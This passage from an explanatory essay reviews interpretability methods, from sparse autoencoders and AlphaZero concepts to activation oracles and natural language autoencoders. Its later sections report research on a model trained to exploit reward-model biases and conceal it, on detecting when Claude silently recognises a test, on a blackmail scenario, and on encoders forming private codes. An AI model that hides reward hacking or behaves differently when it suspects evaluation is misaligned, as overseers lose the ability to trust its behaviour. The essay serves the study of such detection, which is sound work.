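Peng and colleagues suggest that the classifiers did no better because the dictionary items are an imperfect copy of the activation and contain less information. Lost information cannot be the whole explanation, since probes often do better on a later layer of a chess network than on the board itself. The later layer rearranges the information, and the dictionary might have helped in the same way, especially when labels were scarce. The results with few examples are therefore the strongest evidence against the dictionary, since they suggest that it had not made these concepts any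 easier for the classifiers to use.

In each of these tasks the researcher starts with a concept. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to questions whose *answer* is a concept. For example, to find out what makes people click on news headlines, Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected features that predicted clicks, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, including topic models and asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

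Lindsey and colleagues used a similar method to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". An item for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance. Experiments that altered the activations supported this. If the item had responded to animals in general, its activity would have been only weak evidence that the model planned the rhyme.

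"Unknown" has a weak sense in this argument. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines attract clicks. Once an item suggests the idea, people can label the headlines for surprise and test the link without using the autoencoder again. An unreliable item does less harm here than in detection, because even if it misses half the surprising headlines, the new labels will show whether the concept predicts clicks. This is a good defence of the method, but it depends on trustworthy labels at the last step.

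The test also needs new headlines, because in a dictionary of 10,000 items unrelated to clicks, about 500 will still pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance.

Peng and colleagues accept that the division is not strict, since some later work reports better results for autoencoders on known concepts. They also propose using discovered concepts to build interpretable classifiers. Researchers could use an autoencoder to find which concepts predict the outcome, remove any they consider unfair or spurious, and build the classifier from the rest, instead of listing the concepts for a bottleneck model in advance. They would still have to make sure that the concepts' names describe what the classifier uses.

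### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If people have no word for a concept, reading examples may not suggest one. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* looked for such concepts in AlphaZero and tried to pass them on without naming them. The paper defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that another agent can learn it and use it to solve a task.

The researchers took a continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse one that it rejected, and ran the positions from both through the network. They then looked for a vector v that gives the preferred continuation the higher score at every step:

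minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t.

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation at step t of the preferred continuation, and zₜ⁻ is that of the rejected one. In practice the scores must differ by a margin, because v = 0 meets every condition as written. Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers and the margin is 1. The preferred continuation gives (2, 1) and then (3, 1), while the rejected one gives (1, 1) and then (1, 2). The vector (1, 0) satisfies the conditions, with scores of 2 against 1 and 3 against 1. The vector (1, −1) also satisfies them, but the method chooses (1, 0) because its absolute values add up to 1 rather than 2. When a plan works by preventing something, the method reverses the inequality.

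AlphaZero's preference separates the positive examples from the negative ones, so no person labels anything at this stage. To check whether the optimisation produces meaningful vectors, the researchers tested it on concepts with human labels. At one late layer, the vectors ranked held-out examples correctly 92% of the time for expert-selected strategic themes and 76% of the time for concepts from Stockfish. Strengthening the vector for a theme could also improve the network's moves in puzzles on that theme.

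The search for new concepts began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. The researchers then filtered the concepts in two stages, first by whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, they chose as a student an earlier version of the network that agreed with AlphaZero's move less than 20% of the time. They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. These students improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

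The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers collected activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They tried to reconstruct each concept vector from the main directions in each set, and kept the concept only if the error was smaller with AlphaZero's games, regardless of how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

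The novelty test compares the positions in two sets of games, so it measures only indirectly what the players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely occurs in human games because opponents avoid it. Strong players are the best judges of novelty, and the study had four: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages the study reports.

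| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying and 24 of 52 (46%) afterwards. If the puzzles were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 percentage points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the fourth player gained only one puzzle, and four puzzles per concept are too few to show which concepts the players learned.

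It is also unclear what the players learned. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have noticed that the answers tended to be surprising and started looking for surprising moves. The researchers controlled for general improvement in the student networks by training some of them on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. A second group of players could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions between the two tests. If that group had improved as much, the concepts themselves would have contributed little. The scoring may also have been too strict, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

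The comments give some idea of what was new. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and stands better because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

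The researchers describe this concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. Of the human-labelled concepts they compared it with, space and recapture had the strongest links to it. For another concept, which a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, one of the strongest links was a negative one with king safety. Because these descriptions use ordinary chess vocabulary, the study is better evidence that AlphaZero combines familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways, as the researchers suggest, than that it has concepts that existing words can't describe.

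### Motifs written as programs

Language models can now write programs for concepts that no person has proposed. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had eight language models write such programs using a method called BinProp. A model proposes a *motif*, a short Python function that returns True or False for any board. BinProp runs the function on 100,000 positions that are clearly better for the player to move and 100,000 that are clearly worse. For example, "the player is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the first group and 5.5% of the second, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap is more than one percentage point and the motif does not largely duplicate a better one. BinProp then gives the model the results, and the model tries again, 100 times in all. The eight models produced 192 motifs.

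BinProp explains why one move is better than another by selecting motifs that usually hold after the better move and not after the worse one. Press and Golubev tested the selected motifs on three groups of eight new boards. The first group followed the better move, the second followed the worse one, and the third followed the better move and then a mistake that lost the advantage. Boards in the third group look much like those in the first, so they expose accidental differences between the first two groups. In one test, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true in the third. The third group serves the same purpose as the edited reviews in Klein's study of probes.

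A motif's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. When Press and Golubev asked the language model Fable 5 directly for motifs, the average score was 3.1%. With BinProp it was 29.6%, the highest of any model. BinProp improved the scores of all eight models, including in Go, where Fable 5's score rose from 15.9% to 31.4%.

A function that answered by coin toss would be right about half the time, but its lowest accuracy across three groups of eight boards would average about 35%. The best chess score is below that. This doesn't mean the motifs are less informative than coin tosses, because a real motif tends to give the same answer on many similar boards and can easily be wrong about an entire group. The scores show that BinProp's motifs are better than the ones it replaces, but they don't show that the motifs separate the boards well.

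To help assess how much chess knowledge the motifs contain, Press and Golubev also built simple evaluators that predicted Stockfish's evaluation from a weighted sum of ten true-or-false motifs. Each evaluator is a small concept bottleneck model made from discovered concepts. Because each motif has only two possible values, it cannot leak extra information through a finely graded score. Sets of motifs with higher scores tended to agree more often with Stockfish about which continuation was better, with a correlation of 0.66.

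Fifteen titled players also compared explanations from BinProp with explanations from direct prompting, without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, which would mean no preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time, so experts do not share a firm standard for a good chess explanation.

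The method uses outcome labels from a chess engine instead of concept labels. It does not use the engine's activations, and Press and Golubev do not claim that the motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning. People can learn something about chess from a motif that predicts good positions, but a researcher would still have to train a probe to find out whether a network represents that motif.

Such a probe would have perfectly consistent labels, but its result might be hard to describe. For example, one model's motif counts material only in a block of sixteen central squares. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas. One of them, "concrete target", can be true because of a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, subject to further conditions. Unlike king safety, which is a familiar idea that no program quite captures, "concrete target"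 is an exact program that doesn't quite match any familiar idea.

### New words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for machine concepts, as people often do when they need to refer repeatedly to something that has no name. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and the unit became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new word would have reminded everyone that what the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet examined.

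They consider the objection that existing words are enough because a long description can always replace a missing word. They accept that such a description may exist, but reply that people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houseboats. A useful new word must also be general enough to apply often and specific enough to convey information.

One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model stays fixed, so the model behaves differently only when someone uses the word. Each training example is a prompt containing the word, with a preferred and a rejected answer. In one experiment, the word was meant to convey a human idea of variety. Without it, the language model Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, and 100 guesses had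 only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Adding the word to the prompt made its guesses much more varied.

Another experiment went in the opposite direction and tried to capture which answers Gemma rates as good. Gemma answered each request several times and rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a word to favour the highest-rated ones. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma produced answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. The difference is modest, but Gemma gives most answers a 4. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which fits the finding that refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers.

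As that example shows, the new word lets people ask for any number of examples of a concept they don't understand, and combine the concept with ordinary words. They still have to study the examples to learn what the word means, just as they would with an item in a dictionary. A preference for confident answers over refusals is also a mild test, because it is easy to explain. Nobody has shown that people can use this method to learn a word for a concept as foreign as AlphaZero's may be.

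New terms would also help with probes. For example, a researcher could call a result "Stockfish king safety" instead of "king safety", which is a claim the labels can support.

### Moves with no explanation

Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. They suggest that the move may have been based on a general concept that people had not thought of. It may also simply have worked, without any such concept.

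Chess has many moves that are provably correct but may have no short explanation that would also help in other positions. Programmers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate to build endgame tables, which give the correct result and a best move for any position with seven or fewer pieces. Some of the wins take hundreds of moves, and strong players who go through them often see no plan. The proof that each move is correct is a list of what follows every reply.

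Unlike a table, AlphaZero's network cannot store a separate answer for every position, so its evaluations have to rely on regularities, though these may be too complex for people to learn. Its search, however, can find a move that works only because of the details of one position. The method for extracting concepts uses both the network and the search, so some of the vectors it finds may reflect only such details.

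The teaching test offers some protection against mistaking the details of one position for a concept. A student network that improves on new positions after practice on other examples must have learned something that carries over. Failure is less informative, because the AlphaZero researchers looked only for concepts that a single sparse, linear vector can represent. They acknowledge that a plan may depend on several concepts at once, so they could have missed a concept that exists.

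A move that illustrates no concept can still be explained by the sequence of moves that follows it. Press and Golubev left forced checkmates out of their tests for this reason. If every reply to a sacrifice loses within four moves, that fully explains why the sacrifice works, but a sequence of 200 moves would be useless to a person as an explanation. The grandmasters still missed 28 of their 52 puzzles after studying AlphaZero's analysis, and the results do not show how many of the moves they missed illustrate a concept they had failed to learn and how many were correct only because of the calculation.

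## Descriptions of activations in free text

A probe tests for one property, and a dictionary of discovered features can describe an activation only as a combination of those features. Ordinary language can describe things nobody has listed. Some researchers therefore train a language model to take an activation as input and either answer questions about it or describe it freely.

Free-text descriptions of activations don't require anyone to choose the concepts beforehand or name them afterwards. But a description can be false, and checking it requires other evidence about what the activation contains.

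### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made them in *Activation Oracles* by fine-tuning copies of four language models. Each oracle reads activations from the model it was copied from.

The prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

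h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

Since v/|v| has length 1, the added part is always as long as h. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), the added part is (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). This scaling lets the oracle handle activations from different layers, and even differences between two activations.

Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds:

- Questions about instructions. A model talks to a user after an instruction to act like a pirate, for example, and the oracle has to describe the assistant's tone from the activations.
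- Yes/no questions from seven labelled datasets, for example about whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- Text prediction. The oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

Text prediction needs no labels, because the text itself supplies the right answer, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like.

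The researchers then tested the oracles on tasks unlike those in their training. In one test, they used 20 models that others had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining a model's internals. In another, they fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, gave the oracle activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked for the person's favourite food or sport. For the openly available models, accuracy was about 14%, against 5% for an untrained copy. The oracles had never received activations from a fine-tuned model during training, so these results are signs of generalisation.

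The 14% figure is hard to judge because the activations may not contain the facts in a readable form. Linear probes reached only 25% on a similar dataset. The oracle also tends to answer even with little evidence, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

### Reconstructing the text instead of reading the state

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to refute, and confidently false when the researchers pressed for specifics. It also offers *text inversion* as a simpler explanation for many apparent successes. Suppose a user insists that a poor essay is brilliant, and a researcher asks the oracle whether the model is about to flatter the user. The oracle could reconstruct the user's message from the activation and then guess, as anyone reading the message could. A correct answer would show that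 the activation contains the message, but not whether the model is inclined to flatter.

The training encourages this because it mostly consists of predicting nearby text. The tests with secret words and invented people avoid the problem because the answers don't appear in the input. Their modest scores are therefore better evidence for the method than high scores on questions about the text would be.

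Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to remove the confounder from the training questions. They had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split a passage of written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's words but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the old questions with these raised the average score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale where guessing scores 0. With other changes, such as using activations from five layers, the score reached 0.435.

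However, Sonnet had to guess which answers the activations contained. If the activations do not contain the answer, the example trains the oracle to make something up, which is the fault Bauer and colleagues found in the older questions.

In one test, they give the oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts and check whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recovered those tokens would give the same answer each time. But one that reconstructed the earlier text would pass, so the test rules out only the crudest kind of text inversion. A more direct test is to compare the oracle with a model that receives all the text so far but no activations. Bauer and colleagues did this once and found similar performance, but they do not consider the result strong evidence.

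They also trained oracles on specific tasks that had labels. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, so a researcher with labels could have used the simpler probes for those tasks.

Labels are useful even for interpreting a yes/no answer. On a test of flattery, the original oracle nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 0.50, but the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.83. A researcher needs a threshold to turn these probabilities into reliable answers, and labelled examples are the obvious way to set one.

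For open questions, Bauer and colleagues suggest asking ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight samples agree. On the secret-word task, this filter kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 46.6% without it. They could measure the improvement only because they knew the words. With an unknown concept, ten matching answers might all repeat the same mistake, as three raters might if they all flagged swear words.

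### Natural language autoencoders

If a researcher asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the question itself suggests an answer, so "yes" may be just a plausible guess. Unprompted descriptions avoid this problem, but producing them requires a different kind of training because there is no question with a known answer to train on.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed such a method at Anthropic. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The *verbaliser* turns an activation h into a text z. The *reconstructor* sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. If R(z) is its attempt, training minimises the average of

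‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations and the texts the verbaliser writes for them. The idea resembles a sparse autoencoder, with sentences in place of a dictionary.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is the r² from the chess study applied to whole activations instead of concept labels. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which texts that lead to better reconstructions become more likely.

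The loss does not require the text to make sense, and in some early experiments the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore added a first stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read the beginnings of many texts and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking" about at the end of each excerpt to predict the next word. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage typically brought the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for large changes in the verbaliser's output helped keep it readable.

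Each summary is a proxy label that records what Claude guessed from the text alone, although the researchers call the method unsupervised. They accept that using these guesses introduces unknown biases. The later improvement needed no labels. It shows that the two models learned to pass more information about the activation through the text, but not whether the sentences also became more accurate.

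### Checking the descriptions against other evidence

The best evidence for the method comes from cases where a description led to a prediction that researchers could check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply well before the reply began, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

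The researchers suspected that the training data contained messages translated into English alongside untranslated replies. They searched and found such data. A false lead would probably have turned up nothing, so this is strong evidence that the descriptions were useful, though it doesn't confirm every sentence in them.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it and observing how the model's output changes. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two resulting activations to steer the model at that one position.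 About half the time, the steered model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Editing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steering with the difference produced many more odd numbers, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

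The auditing test had a known answer because researchers had planted it. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to find the common cause of these behaviors. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts when it had the autoencoder but no access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3%.

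This is a clear improvement, though the auditor still failed most of the time. The researchers had also chosen a layer where earlier work had found a relevant feature. Autoencoders trained at a later layer did not produce the key terms, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

It's also unclear where the answer came from. The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the fictional study. When it received an activation from a recipe with chocolate, it may itself have connected the chocolate to the study. If so, the description would not show that the audited model was representing the study when it wrote the recipe. An auditor might not mind, since the description reveals the motive either way.

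### False details

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. For the couplet, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another included a specific source that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than those about specific details, and that statements repeated at several positions were more likely to be true. They therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes.

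With more training, the variance explained kept rising, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat. Deleting a true statement worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements were false.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain how a false description can still allow good reconstruction. They imagine a description with two parts: that an activation responds to words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the first part to find the right activation, the second part could be false or missing without changing the score.

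Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much specific claims in a description matter to the reconstruction. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 claims from the output of a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B to a false alternative, leaving the rest of the description alone. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test also missed 72% of the claims that matter, the true share would be only about 7%.

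Dingeto also built a small artificial setting where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false statements carried real information. For example, the verbaliser might write "mirror" whenever the story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn that "mirror" meant a lamp. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the coded statements mostly lost their effect, while true ones kept theirs.

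Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. This made little difference to the reconstruction, so codes based on word order or phrasing are unlikely. But translation preserves the meaning of a word like "mirror", so their test could miss the kind of code that Dingeto found.

Training can also penalise false statements. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) based a reward on a language model's check of the verbaliser's claims against the text. Using this reward throughout training reduced false claims but made the descriptions vague. Using it only in a short final phase made the claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. However, the language model could check only claims about the text before or after the activation.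 It was instructed to neither reward nor penalise claims about the model's inner state, which nobody could check but which often matter most to an auditor.

Bazzani and Mossing also built tests in which an experiment supplies the label. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, marking the right answer in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. If the model chose the marked wrong answer, they removed the mark and asked again. They counted the model as misled by the mark if it switched to the right answer, and as not misled if it gave the same wrong answer. They then tested whether descriptions of the activation at the last mark could distinguish the two cases. Scores improved during the first 100 training steps but not afterwards, and improvements to the autoencoder did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may contain little information about what the model would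 have done without the mark.

Another of their tests gives some evidence that descriptions can add to what a reader gets from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the original text. The activations therefore held information that was missing from the model's direct answers. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable reader would not have needed the descriptions.

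### Validation by expected change

Anthropic wanted to use the descriptions to detect when Claude recognises a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for this, because nobody can observe what the model believes, so they changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction.

To compute the measure, the researchers took 50 random tokens from a model's response and had a language model grade the description at each. They counted the response as test-aware if at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers had graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the model grader agreed with them on 97%. These human labels record what a description means, not whether it is true.

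The researchers made three comparisons using Opus 4.6:

- **Tests and real use.** The measure was higher on many tests than in real conversations. Anthropic gives figures of 26% for a set of programming problems, 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and under 1% for ordinary use of its chat service. The model never voiced any suspicion in the destructive-behaviour test.
- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a similar prompt without this statement. Steering with the direction raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and steering against it lowered the measure.
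- **Realistic rewriting.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to resemble real requests. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The measure was equal or lower for all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be chance.

Together, these results make it very unlikely that the measure is only noise. The measure also stayed low on real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around its safeguards, so it does not simply respond to harmful content.

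But the same results would be expected if the descriptions tracked how artificial a prompt looks, as Šekrst and Geld point out. The rewritten chemistry question no longer looks like an exam, so a measure of exam format would fall as well. Bayes' rule shows how little such a result can do to separate the two explanations:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the measure tracks belief) / P(result if it tracks format).

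Suppose the measure would fall with probability 0.9 if it tracked belief and 0.8 if it tracked format. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, observing a fall raises the probability that the measure tracks belief only from 50% to 53%. If the alternative were instead noise, which would produce a fall half the time, the same result would raise that probability from 50% to 64%.

The steering result has a similar weakness. It shows that the descriptions mention testing more often when researchers add information about testing to the activations, but not that such a mention reflects the model's belief when there is no steering. The verbaliser is a capable language model, and it may recognise a famous set of programming problems from an activation that contains only the content of the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than it would be if they asked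 the model directly, because the verbaliser receives one activation and not the whole conversation. Their argument is reasonable, but they describe it as speculation.

When Opus 4.6 faced a scenario that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, it sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test. These statements provided a partial label for suspicion. The rate of suspicion measured from the activation descriptions should have included these cases, but it was lower than the rate of written suspicion, partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from each long response. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not express it, so the method missed some of the clearest cases.

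The percentages themselves mean little, as the researchers acknowledge. If each description independently had a probability p of mentioning a test, a response would count as test-aware with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

This reaches 26% when p is only 0.6%. With 200 descriptions per response instead of 50, the same p would give about 70%. So the measure can support the claim that one set of prompts arouses more suspicion than another, if it tracks suspicion at all, but not the claim that the model suspects a test 26% of the time.

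Validation by expected change replaces the label for a single input with a judgement that the model should be more suspicious of one prompt than of another. People can often make this judgement when they can't say what the model believes about either prompt. The method still needs a source for the judgement. Here, Claude wrote the realistic versions and another copy of Claude judged whether they were more realistic.

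The judgement is most useful when the model's belief and the prompt's format should affect the measure differently. A researcher could keep an exam question word for word and change only the evidence about who is asking. The model organism that marks its answers with § passed a similar test, since the sign almost disappeared when the prompt stated that there was no evaluation. With descriptions, the verbaliser might just repeat that statement, so the researcher would also need to check whether the model's behaviour changed along with the measure.
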